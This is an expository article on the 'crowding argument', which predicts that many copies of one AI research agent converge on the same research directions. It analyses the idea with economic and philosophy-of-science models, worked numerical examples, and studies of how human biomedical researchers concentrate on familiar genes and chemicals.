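# Crowding and homogenization among AI research agents that share the same learned priors

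## What is the crowding argument?

An AI research agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out research tasks with some independence. The crowding argument is the prediction that if large numbers of these agents are copies of one model, they will concentrate on the few research directions that the model rates as promising and do almost no work on other known directions. A *research direction* here is any question or approach that a researcher or agent can work on, such as one gene, one method or one hypothesis.

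### How an agent picks a direction

On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a literature search and a place to run code. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. A research agent chooses its direction early. It reads some literature, lists candidate ideas, ranks them by how new, feasible and promising they look, and tests the top one or few in experiments. When it ranks the ideas, it has no results of its own, so it has little to rely on besides what it has just read and what the model learned in training.

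*The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. Separate modules generate an idea, check it against the literature, plan the methods, write and run the code, and draft and review the paper. The user writes only general instructions and a description of the data. A paper took about 30 minutes and cost about $4, and experts on the team judged the results to be at the level of a good undergraduate or early graduate student. That judgment is old, since Denario's models date from 2025, but the price matters more for crowding than the quality does.

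Agents vary a lot in how much they choose for themselves. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants, for which a human sets every goal, from collaborators, which propose hypotheses that humans then filter, and "scientists", which do everything from formulating the problem to writing the manuscript. The crowding argument applies in full only to "scientists". It is weaker for collaborators because humans filter their hypotheses, but it still applies because thousands of humans may be filtering much the same list.

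Populations of agents are already large. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic puts 26% of its AI research and development at a level where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. None of the work it measured has reached the next level, where the AI identifies the problem by itself. The crowding argument is therefore partly about a situation that doesn't exist yet, in which large numbers of agents choose research directions.

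### The premises

1. Copies of one model share a *learned prior*: the expectations about what is likely to work that the model acquired in training and brings to every new problem.
2. Because they share it, they rank research directions alike.
3. Returns within a direction diminish. The *marginal payoff* of a direction, which is the expected gain from adding one more researcher or agent to it, falls as more of them arrive.
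4. Nothing makes a copy take account of what the other copies are doing.

**Conclusion:** the favoured directions fill up past the point where an extra agent would do more good elsewhere, and the others go to waste.

Let V_i(n) be the expected value of putting n agents on direction i. The marginal payoff of one more agent is V_i(n+1) − V_i(n). With diminishing returns, a good division of labour makes these marginal payoffs roughly equal across the directions in use. A copy that ignores the others compares V_i(1) across directions instead. This correctly identifies the best direction for a single researcher, but all N copies then choose it. The result is *crowding*, in which a direction gets more effort than its returns justify while known alternatives get too little.

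This differs from *herding*, in which people choose a direction because others have chosen it or because of pressures that push everyone the same way. The copies in the argument don't need to observe one another.

The four premises differ in standing. Premise 1 is a design choice when one company starts thousands of copies of one model, since the company could have mixed models. Across companies, it is an empirical question. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues point out that different models learn from broadly similar text, but how similar this makes their priors has to be measured.

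Premise 4 is a design choice as well. It describes a *swarm*, meaning many agents in a shared environment with no one assigning tasks and no formal rules for dividing the work. Within Denario, a planning agent breaks the task into sub-tasks and assigns an agent to each, so the system is not a swarm internally. But this only divides the work within one paper. Two astronomers who run the system separately may still get the same idea at the same time, and the literature check cannot detect the overlap until one of them has published.

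Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and how well it holds depends on the field. If twelve agents test the same gene with the same assay, they will mostly repeat one another once the second or third has confirmed the result. A big engineering problem might occupy a hundred agents before adding another becomes much less useful.

Premise 2 is also empirical, and it is less secure than it looks. Models generate text with some randomness, so two copies with the same instructions do not write the same thing. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex twenty times each to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already tested with the same data. The runs shared no memory. Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams. Claude Code tried about 53 statistical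 specifications per run, compared with about 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of twenty human teams.

This counts against a crude version of premise 2, in which copies simply do the same thing, but rejecting the premise itself would be harder to justify. An agent that tries many specifications within each run may still try the same ones every time. The agents' plans also varied less in size than the humans'. Every agent run planned between 14 and 21 specifications, while the human teams planned between 4 and 21. Most importantly, the experimenters fixed the question in advance, so the experiment tests whether copies choose different methods. Premise 2 is about whether they choose different directions, and testing that requires measuring the ideas agents propose when nobody gives them a question.

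### Crowding and homogenization

Crowding is easy to confuse with *homogenization*, which is a narrowing of the range of ideas that a population considers at all, however well it divides its effort among them. Suppose twelve agents are looking for the gene behind a disease. They all list genes A, B and C as candidates, rank A first, and work on A. Assigning four agents to each gene would fix this crowding. But if the cause is gene D, which the literature hardly mentions and no agent listed, the agents will fail even with their effort perfectly divided. They need another source of candidates, perhaps a different model or a biologist with an unusual hunch.

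Neither remedy can replace the other. A rota can only cover genes that someone has thought of, and a longer list helps little if all twelve agents still start at the top of it.

### Where the idea comes from

The crowding argument builds on a formal model of hiring from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). The paper studied *monoculture*, in which many decisions rest on the same model or method, so their errors coincide. It showed that monoculture can do harm even without an outside shock. The usual worry about monoculture does involve a shock, and comes from farming, where a field with a single crop does well until the wrong pathogen arrives.

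In one hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both firms. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, they have the same ranking, so the firm that hires second gets the candidate ranked second.

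Compare a second firm with an independent ranking of equal accuracy. Sometimes its favourite has already gone, and it takes its own number two, which is on average no worse than the shared number two. At other times its favourite is still there, and it gets a first choice where it would otherwise have had a second. Write σ for the first firm's ranking and π for the second firm's own, with subscripts for the true value of the candidate in each place. The expected gain from independence is then

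E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1{π₁ ≠ σ₁}],

where the last term equals 1 when the two favourites differ and 0 otherwise. The gain is positive whenever, in cases of disagreement at the top, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second.

The main theorem adds one more condition, that a firm moving second does better when its rival's ranking is noisier. When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would make better hires in total if both kept their human evaluators than if both adopted that algorithm. This is not true of every more accurate algorithm, because if the shared ranking were entirely correct, both firms using it would give the best possible outcome.

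The theorem shows that the loss can occur but does not determine its size. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

The problem is worse in research than in hiring because research agents can also duplicate each other's work. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, only one firm can hire a given candidate, so duplication is impossible and all the harm comes from lost independence. In research, twelve agents can all take gene A. Preventing that overlap does not restore independence, because later assignments inherit the same mistakes as the first if a rota draws them all from one ranking.

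In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) apply the farming metaphor to science, focusing on human scientists who rely on AI tools. They warn of "monocultures of knowing", in which one approach to asking and settling questions displaces the alternatives. Their precedent is the rise of online studies in social science, when self-report questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour because they are easy to put online. They expect AI tools to cause a similar drift towards questions that the tools handle well, along with an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all testable hypotheses. The drift is homogenization in the terms above, and the illusion would make it hard for the scientists to notice. Messeri and Crockett base their argument on earlier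 research on cognition and science, and do not measure any narrowing.

Messeri and Crockett also describe a "monoculture of knowers", the loss of different kinds of people from research. Human experts differ from one another in ways that copies of a model do not. Experts share a prior too, since they read the same journals, but only loosely. The 73 human teams in the immigration study started from identical data and reached estimates that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Messeri and Crockett also cite research that found a correlation between the topics scientists choose and their race and gender, which suggests that life history influences which directions people pursue. Two copies of a model have identical weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) and no private past. Any differences between them must come from their instructions, their tools,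 the documents they read and the randomness in their output.

Copies are also cheap to make and work fast. A laboratory that wants a hundred more specialists has to find a hundred people with different training and different past failures, whereas an organisation can start the same agent a hundred times. At half an hour per paper, these agents could fill a research direction in an afternoon, before anyone has published the result that would have sent the rest elsewhere. Telling the copies about one another isn't enough to prevent this, because if each of the twelve reasons that gene A will be crowded and moves to gene B, all twelve arrive at B. They need a way to break the tie, such as a coin toss or a number assigning each agent a place on the list.

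Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, who built the research agent Denario, report that in some of their test cases it had difficulty proposing new research questions or spotting unexpected findings. They fear that agents with similar training will keep extending the existing literature, which they call "perpetual normal science" after Thomas Kuhn's term for routine work within an accepted framework. Later models trained on the agents' papers could strengthen this tendency. They also raise the possibility that an agent will make a calculation, wrongly judge the result uninteresting and so block a promising direction. This is more serious with copies of an agent than with people, because the next copy to look may well make the same misjudgement.

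The developers' evidence is a pattern they noticed in a handful of their own examples, with no human comparison group. They also see an opposite tendency, in which researchers use agents to try risky ideas they would otherwise avoid, because a failed project may cost little when the agent is cheap. They think homogenization can be avoided by designing agents better and keeping human scientists involved.

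There are three main replies to the crowding argument. The first is that convergence may be correct, if the shared ranking is accurate and more agents can still do useful work in the favoured direction. The second is that giving agents different models, instructions or reading can create diversity, so that premise 2 fails. The third is that a *planner*, a person or agent that decides what every other agent works on, can divide the work so that premise 4 no longer holds. But a planner that runs on the same model would still be dividing up a list from the same prior.

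## How much is lost when everyone picks the same direction?

The crowding argument predicts waste without giving an amount. To get an amount, we need a definite form for V(n), the expected value of putting n agents on a direction. The simplest version assumes that each agent solves the direction with probability p, independently of the others, and that a solution is worth v however many agents find it. All n agents fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

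V(n) = v(1 − (1 − p)^n),

and one more agent adds

V(n+1) − V(n) = v·p(1 − p)^n.

The second formula holds because a new agent adds value only if it succeeds and every agent already working on that direction has failed. When p = 0.20, the first agent adds 0.20v, the sixth adds 0.066v and the twelfth adds 0.017v.

### Twelve agents and three directions

Suppose twelve agents face three directions, each worth 1, and each agent has probability p = 0.20, 0.15 or 0.10 of solving the first, second or third direction if it works on it. If the agents are copies that ignore one another, they all choose the first. They solve it with probability 0.93 and solve nothing else, so the expected number of directions solved is 0.93.

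Placing the agents one at a time, each where it adds most, gives the best division. The first two go to the first direction (adding 0.20 and 0.16), and the third goes to the second direction (adding 0.15). The eighth agent is the first to go to the third direction. The final division is 5, 4 and 3 agents, and the last agent on each direction adds between 0.08 and 0.09, so the marginal payoffs are nearly equal.

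| Agents on each direction | First solved | Second solved | Third solved | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 0 (copies ignoring one another) | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 7, 5, 0 (self-interested agents sharing credit) | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 5, 4, 3 (best division) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 1.42 |

Crowding loses about a third of what the twelve agents could achieve, but that fraction depends heavily on how hard the directions are. If all three probabilities are divided by ten, the twelfth agent on the first direction still adds 0.016, more than the 0.015 that a first agent would add on the second. All twelve should then take the first direction, and nothing is lost. With 120 agents on these harder directions, crowding is wasteful again, because the last agents to join the first direction add less than 0.002 each. The loss depends roughly on the number of agents multiplied by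 p, so running many cheap agents can create crowding on problems where a few human teams would not.

Philosophers of science studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a community of chemists who all want to find the structure of one molecule. Each chemist has a better chance with X-ray crystallography than with guesswork and model-building, so they all use X-rays. But in this case only model-building can reveal the structure, so they never find it.

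Kitcher gives each method a success probability of p_i(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. This has the same shape as the formula above, except for the ceiling p_i, which no amount of effort can exceed. If N workers choose between two methods and at most one method can succeed, the best number to put on the more promising one is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

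Splitting the workers beats concentrating them whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. So if one method is twice as promising as the other, assigning every worker to it is best only if kN is at most about 0.69.

Crowding does more harm when a direction may be unsolvable no matter how many agents try it. Suppose each of the three directions has an even chance of being a dead end, and that an agent's chance of solving a direction doubles if it isn't. A lone agent's overall chances are then the same as before. But twelve agents all working on the first direction now solve it with probability 0.50, while the best division, four agents on each direction, solves 1.11 directions on average. The loss from crowding has grown from a third to more than half, because extra agents can succeed where others fail only if the direction is solvable.

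### What happens when agents compete for credit

Kitcher suggested that selfish scientists might do better than high-minded ones. Suppose the chemists care only about a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist's chance is then the method's probability of success divided by the number of people using it. Crowding lowers that chance, so some chemists switch to the other method. Under favourable conditions the split settles near p₁ : p₂, which is close to the best division when the two methods are about equally promising.

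Under the same rule, the twelve agents split 7, 5 and 0 across the three directions. Each agent on the first direction expects 0.113 in credit, and each agent on the second expects 0.111. An agent moving to the third would expect only 0.10, so none does. That move would add 0.10 to the total, whereas the seventh agent on the first direction adds only 0.052. The total would be higher if agents compared marginal payoffs instead of average ones.

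Still, the total is 1.35, only about 5% below the best. The loss is small even though no agent works on the third direction, because most of the agents who would have worked on it are doing something nearly as useful. Counting neglected directions is therefore a poor way to measure the loss from crowding.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why science follows the priority rule, which rewards only the first to make a discovery, however close the others were. He treats the rule as a way to distribute effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. For equally able agents who don't mind risk, a prize for the first to succeed has the same expected value as an equal share of the credit. The priority rule would therefore also produce 7, 5 and 0 here, which works well, though not perfectly.

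Economists have found a similar bias when directions differ in value. In Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, a fixed number of researchers spread themselves over open problems and split the value of each solution. Too many go to the problems with the highest returns. Their smallest case has two researchers and two problems, worth z_H and z_L. One researcher solves a problem with probability p, and two solve it with probability q. Both should work on the valuable problem if

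(q − p)z_H ≥ p·z_L,

but both will choose to if

½q·z_H ≥ p·z_L.

Suppose each researcher independently has a 20% chance of solving a problem (p = 0.20), so two working on the same problem have a 36% chance that at least one succeeds (q = 0.36). Assigning both to the more valuable problem is justified only if it is worth at least 1.25 times the other, but both will choose it once it is worth 1.11 times as much. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that patents do not fix this, because they grant rights over solutions and the crowding occurs because nobody owns the open problem.

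In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, Kleinberg and Oren (2011) examine the complaint that some questions earn more credit than they deserve. They show that sharing credit in proportion to importance can distribute effort badly, and that credit which looks misallocated can correct this. In the twelve-agent example, rewarding the second direction at 10% above its true value and the third at 50% above is enough to correct the distribution, because the only stable division is then 5, 4 and 3.

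Setting the right premiums is difficult because it requires knowing the success probability of the third direction, on which nobody is working. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) draw the related conclusion that innovation policy has to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't, and that patents and prizes that ignore these inventions may fail.

Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, report Kleinberg and Oren's result that, when credit is shared equally, the best division of researchers among projects is worth at most twice what self-interested researchers achieve. A simple case comes close to this bound. Suppose twelve agents choose among twelve directions that are all certain to succeed. One is worth 1, and the other eleven are worth slightly less than 1/12 each. If all twelve agents choose the first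 direction, each gets 1/12, so none of them gains by leaving. The total is then 1, but it would be almost 1.92 if each agent took a different direction.

This bound doesn't apply to a population of copies that ignore one another, because it depends on agents losing credit when they share a direction. Carmon and colleagues also consider what happens if every successful researcher gets full credit, however many others succeed. Everyone then picks whatever looks best for a lone researcher, as the copies in the crowding argument do. If twelve agents choose among twelve directions, all certain to succeed and one slightly more valuable than the rest, they all take that one. They solve one problem when they could have solved twelve, and the loss grows with the number of agents.

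Designers could give AI agents an objective that includes some rivalry. Carmon and colleagues propose a "scoop penalty", which lowers a researcher's payoff when someone else succeeds on the same project, and suggest it might suit "robotic researchers". For identical researchers, it reduces the worst-case ratio from 2 to below 1.5. At the strongest setting they plot, the twelve agents split 6, 5 and 1 across directions, and the total rises from 1.35 to 1.39. But the agents need to know how many others are on each direction, or at least learn it through repeated choices. Random choice and central assignment can also spread the agents out.

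### When copies repeat one another

So far the agents on a direction have made independent attempts, which is a generous assumption for copies of one model. Suppose that, with probability one half, all agents on a direction make the same attempt and so succeed or fail together. If all twelve are on the first direction, the expected number solved is

½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.93 = 0.57.

Four independent agents would do slightly better than that (0.59). Dividing the agents 5, 4 and 3 across directions still raises the total to 0.94, but this is only about what twelve independent agents achieved when they all picked the first direction. Dividing the agents better cannot recover what the copies lose by repeating one another within a direction.

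Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, ask whether competing researchers choose projects that are too similar. Two firms each pick a project, and the more similar the projects, the more their successes and failures coincide. Society benefits only from the better result, whichever firm produces it, but each firm wants that result to be its own. When a firm picks a project less like its rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if the firm fails. This benefits society but not the firm, so the two firms choose projects that are too similar.

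Suppose two researchers use the same approach, which works with probability 0.20, and share the credit if it does. Each has an expected credit of 0.10. If one switched to an independent approach that works with probability 0.10, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 0.20 to 0.28. But the switcher's expected credit would fall to 0.09, because the two would still split the credit if both approaches worked, so neither switches.

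The result holds only if unusual projects cost more or are less likely to work. If the alternative approach also worked with probability 0.20, the researcher would expect 0.18 after switching and would switch. In *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) find that neither society nor firms have any preference for correlation as such in a winner-takes-all model. Dasgupta and Maskin also say that parallel research need not be wasteful, because it is usually worth having several projects when the outcome of any one is uncertain.

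Growth economists summarise duplicated research with a single exponent, λ. In Charles Jones's model, new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to L^λ, where L is the amount of research labour. Doubling the researchers doubles this rate if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some of the newcomers repeat what others are doing. The value of λ matters a lot for large populations of agents. With existing knowledge held fixed, a thousandfold increase in research labour multiplies the rate by about 180 if λ is 0.75, but only by about 32 if λ is 0.5.

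The twelve-agent example suggests that it would be a mistake to apply a value of λ from human research to AI labour. With the best division of agents each time, going from six agents to twelve raises the expected number of solved directions from 0.87 to 1.42, so λ is about 0.70. If all the agents take the first direction, the same doubling raises the expected number from 0.74 to 0.93, and λ is about 0.34. If the copies also make the same attempt half the time, λ falls to about 0.27.

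These are illustrations, not estimates for any real laboratory, but they show that λ depends on how researchers divide the work and how much their attempts differ. A value measured on human scientists reflects the variety and division of labour those scientists had. A forecast that applies this value to copies of one model assumes that the copies will differ as much and divide the work as well, which is in dispute.

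### Where the model fails

The most important factor missing from the calculations above is probably time. They stop after one round of attempts, but agents can move on once they have solved a direction. Suppose the twelve agents work together on the first direction until they solve it, then on the second, then on the third, making fresh attempts each round. They need 3.6 rounds on average to solve all three, compared with 2.6 if they instead divide themselves each round to maximise the expected number solved in that round. Crowding then causes an average delay of one round, rather than the large permanent loss it appeared to cause when the calculation stopped after one round.

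The delay is trivial if a round is half an hour of computation, but serious if it is a two-year clinical trial. Later rounds don't make up for the loss if the first direction is a dead end that the agents never abandon, or if each round repeats earlier failed attempts.

Hopenhayn and Squintani find that losses can also grow over time. When somebody solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to spend time and effort moving to a new one. Competing researchers also rush to solve the best problems, although those problems would keep their value if left for later. Their rough calculations suggest that these dynamic losses can be orders of magnitude larger than static losses. Switching is presumably much easier for software agents than for people who need retraining. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that if switching takes no time or effort and researchers don't duplicate one another's work,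 the best policy can be to put everyone on the most valuable problem and then move them all to the next.

Some projects achieve almost nothing until a large team is in place. The formula is wrong for them because it gives the first agent on a direction the largest marginal payoff. Kitcher considers this case, with a success probability that rises slowly, then quickly after a critical mass, and then levels off. Suppose there are a hundred workers and two almost equally promising methods, each needing forty workers to reach its full potential. If all hundred are on one method, each has a 1% share of that method's prospects. A worker who switched alone would realise only about 0.2% of the other method's potential, so nobody switches, even though the community could fully staff both.

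Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move people to a new method as a group. If ten people switch together, each can expect about 1.6% of the new method's potential, which makes switching worthwhile. Spreading agents as thinly as possible would therefore be a bad response to crowding in a field like this. When there are too few workers to bring even one method to its full potential, the best allocation in Kitcher's model is to put all of them on the better one.

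The model also treats directions as unrelated. In reality, a single mistaken assumption can ruin several at once, which leaves the agents less diversified than their division suggests. Twelve agents spread over three genes gain little if all three depend on the same faulty assay. Success in one direction can also open others. Mandler (2011) argues that scientists who choose the project with the highest expected value will favour slight variations on existing work over new lines of research. The new lines would eventually produce more value, because they are more likely to lead to valuable spin-off projects. If the third direction in the example would open five others, leaving it unexplored loses far more than the 5% calculated above. Mandler adds that less communication among scientists can reduce the problem, as can having some who are secretive and willing to take risks.

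Finally, the formula gives no value to a second success. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof that anyone can check, but an experimental result may be wrong, so independent confirmation is useful. In *Novelty versus Replicability*, Romero (2017) objects on these grounds that Kitcher and Strevens's defence of the priority rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the rule systematically discourages attempts to replicate them. Some apparent overcrowding is therefore useful checking, although copies that all make the same attempt provide much less of it.

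## How strongly do human scientists crowd into the same problems?

Whether a research direction is crowded depends on its returns, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers who study human science count papers and citations instead. These counts show that attention is very unequal, but that isn't always crowding. A gene that drives a common cancer should get more work than one with no known effect on health. Papers are also a poor measure of effort, because one may take a month and another five years, and a failed project often produces no paper.

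### Genes and proteins

Genes offer the cleanest test of crowding because the list of them is finite, and biologists have had almost all of it since the human genome was sequenced around 2000. If scientists had neglected most genes only because they didn't know about them, their attention should then have spread to more genes.

Research on human protein kinases, a family of 518 enzymes that control other proteins, stayed mostly on the same few after a catalogue of the whole family appeared in 2002. Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, ranked the kinases by their number of publications up to that year. The top fifty, about a tenth of the family, had 84% of the publications up to then. The same fifty had 77% from 2003 to 2008 and 74% in 2009. The bottom 300 had 5% in 2009, so an average kinase in the top group had about ninety times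 as many publications that year as an average one in the bottom group.

In a 2011 *Nature* commentary, *Too many roads not taken*, Edwards and colleagues made a similar point about human proteins in general. BioWorld reported that they estimated more than 75% of research activity still went to the 10% of proteins known before the genome was mapped.

In gene-silencing experiments that Isserlin and colleagues cite, most of the kinases that proved essential had few publications. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that biologists found the most important proteins first, because those have the largest effects, and sensibly kept working on them. But researchers do respond to evidence of importance. Three kinases with few publications in 2002, BRAF, PINK1 and LRRK2, had many more by 2009, after geneticists had linked them to disease. Isserlin and colleagues also accept that scientists can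 ask better questions about a protein they understand well.

Their best evidence comes from the nuclear receptors, a family of 48 proteins that respond to hormones and other small molecules. Biologists discovered about thirty of them in the mid-1990s, without knowing what they did. All of them looked like possible drug targets, so there was little reason to rank one above another. Drug companies then tried to make a chemical probe for every receptor, but succeeded for only some. A probe is a molecule that switches a receptor on or off so that biologists can see what it does. By 2009, anyone could buy a high-quality probe for each of the 19 receptors with the most publications, but for only 2 of the other 29.

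Isserlin and colleagues say that they cannot separate causation from correlation here. Suppliers have more reason to sell a probe for a receptor that many people already study, and for some of the neglected receptors, chemists had described probes that worked poorly in cells or never went on sale. But publications on a receptor tended to rise when its probe came out, as we'd expect if probes attract research. Good probes did not displace the most-studied receptors, though. The six receptors with the most publications in 1999 had 71% of the family's total that year and 72% ten years later.

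Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties explains much of why some human genes get more attention than others. By combining these properties with what biologists know about related genes in model organisms, they could accurately predict how many publications a gene has, when the first one appeared and how much funding the gene gets from the US National Institutes of Health.

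This suggests that ease of study and earlier knowledge strongly influence which genes scientists study today, but a property can predict attention for more than one reason. If genes that are active in many tissues get more papers, that may be because they are easier to detect or because they matter more to the body, and the prediction would be equally accurate either way. Similarly, knowledge of a related gene in a model organism such as the fly makes a human gene easier to start on, but biologists may have studied the fly gene because it was important.

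Experiments that measure thousands of genes at once are useful for studying why some genes are neglected, because nobody has to choose a gene beforehand. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* traces where the neglected genes drop out of such research. They often appear among the hits, the genes that an experiment picks out as relevant. The shift towards well-studied genes comes when researchers summarise and write up their results, and it persists in later studies.

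This shift is hard to explain if attention simply follows importance, since the experiment has already given the authors a reason to look at the neglected gene. Some of the shift may still be sensible, because large experiments produce false hits, and a hit is more likely to be real if the gene already has a known role in the disease.

### Links between chemicals

A count of papers per gene would miss scientists who do something new with a well-known molecule. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013, published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans therefore studied connections between molecules. From about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts, they built a network that linked two chemicals whenever both appeared in the same article. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links.

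Foster and colleagues then classified the links in each year's articles from 1983 to 2008. Of these, 85.8% repeated a link that was already in the network, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network. These proportions hardly changed, although there were 22 times as many unexplored links as known ones in 1983 and 188 times as many in 2008. They fitted a model in which scientists choose among the available links, and found a sharply increasing preference for repeating known ones.

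I don't think this increase shows as much as it seems to.

The unexplored links are the pairs of chemicals that no article has mentioned together. There were about 16 billion of them in 2008, and most have no particular reason to interact. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of chemicals, faster than any workforce could explore them. If the share of new links stays constant while the pairs multiply, the model will show a rising preference for old links. Foster and colleagues reply that scientists are missing opportunities even if an overwhelming fraction of the pairs are worthless. That may be true, but the network cannot show how many good pairs remain.

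The 86% figure is a share of links, so it doesn't mean that 86% of articles repeat old work. An article that mentions ten chemicals contributes 45 links, and 44 of them may be familiar pairs that have little to do with its main finding. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes scientists as six times more likely to do "repeat" research than to create new links, which is a stronger claim than a count of links can support.

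Foster and colleagues also compared the rewards. Articles with only known links received 8.38 citations on average in the three years after publication. Those with a new link between known chemicals received 11.00, and those with a new chemical received 12.90. Novelty therefore pays if the project leads to a publication. For a scientist who wants as many citations as possible, a project seeking a new link is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least

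8.38 / 11.00 ≈ 0.76

times that of a safe project. For a new chemical the threshold is 0.65. Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to succeed that often, and conclude that the safe strategy usually pays better. They have no data on failed projects, though, so this conclusion depends on their guess about the failure rate.

The calculation is also about the benefit to the scientist, which can differ from the benefit to the field. Winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than their colleagues did, which suggests that risky work can be very valuable, although prize committees don't see the risky work that failed.

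Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, studied which research strategies would be best for the field as a whole. They modelled science as a sequence of experiments that gradually uncovers a network of relationships between molecules, and counted a strategy as efficient if it uncovered the network in few experiments. According to UChicago Medicine, they tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and found that the efficient ones take more risks and try more distant connections as a field matures. Biomedical scientists instead concentrated more and more on central, well-studied molecules. The researchers also found that publishing more failed experiments would speed up discovery.

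UChicago Medicine gives no figure for how far scientists fall short, and any figure would depend heavily on how the benchmark works. A benchmark of this kind treats replication as waste, because repeating a known link uses resources and uncovers nothing new. It also needs a network that scientists have already filled in. Picking the best of thousands of strategies after seeing that network is much easier than picking one in advance, as scientists have to, even if the strategy itself, such as "prefer distant pairs", doesn't reveal where the links are. The benchmark could also understate the shortfall. If few scientists tried distant pairs, the network will lack many of the distant links that exist, and looking for them will seem less valuable than it is.

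*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* also finds that scientists connect only a small percentage of the available facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and that they connect facts at a higher rate when those facts started out close together in the citation network. It suggests that the other facts may remain unconnected because of lack of resources, lack of interest or negative results. In the last case, scientists would have tried the combination and found nothing, rather than neglected it.

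Repetition is less wasteful when it provides a good check on earlier results. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* uses large-scale experiments to evaluate tens of thousands of published claims about interactions between drugs and genes. Claims from centralised communities, whose members overlap and share methods, were less likely to replicate than claims from decentralised ones. Agreement among ten papers is therefore weaker evidence when the papers come from close collaborators than when they come from independent groups, for much the same reason that copies of a model gain little by repeating the same attempt.

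### Large fields and older scientists

Established ideas might also keep their place because new ones don't get noticed. Chu and Evans (2021) studied this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, using 90 million papers. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, a personal view by an immunologist, summarises their argument that as research in a field intensifies, new papers are cited relatively less, established work becomes harder to challenge, and progress doesn't rise in proportion to investment.

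If the volume of papers causes this, cheap AI agents could make it worse even if they chose very different directions, because human readers would have more papers to get through. But the papers scientists cite may not reflect what they spend their time on. Everyone in a large field could cite the same ten classics while working on a thousand different problems. Large fields are also often mature, so there may be less left to overturn.

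In *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, published in *Science* in May, Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans (2026) followed the careers of 12.5 million scientists who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020 (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). They called a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its references, and novel if it draws on previously unconnected areas. Scientists' papers became more novel and less disruptive as their careers went on, and the average age of their references rose by about one month with each year of their careers. The paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before the scientist's own first publication (Pittwire, 2026).

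A drift of one month per year is slow, because the average publication date of a scientist's references still moves forward by about eleven months every year.

An earlier preprint by three of the same researchers, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), bears more directly on crowding. They compared ten fields between 1980 and 2020 and found that new topics appeared more slowly where a larger share of scientists had been publishing for at least twenty years. The ageing usually came before the slowdown, which is some evidence that ageing contributes to it, but they say they cannot identify the causal mechanism. They also found that scientists who changed institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger colleagues cited newer work.

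The claim about disruption is more controversial. The *Science* article uses an index that divides later papers into three groups: N_i papers cite only the paper in question, N_j cite both it and its references, and N_k cite only its references. The index is

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k).

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 with three citations, if two come from papers that don't cite its references and one comes from a paper that does. Using the article's own data, they also found that Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero. China's share was 26.9%, although the average career age of scientists was almost the same in all three countries. They suggest that the index may reflect referencing practices in small or underfunded research systems, or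 a preference for local references over international ones.

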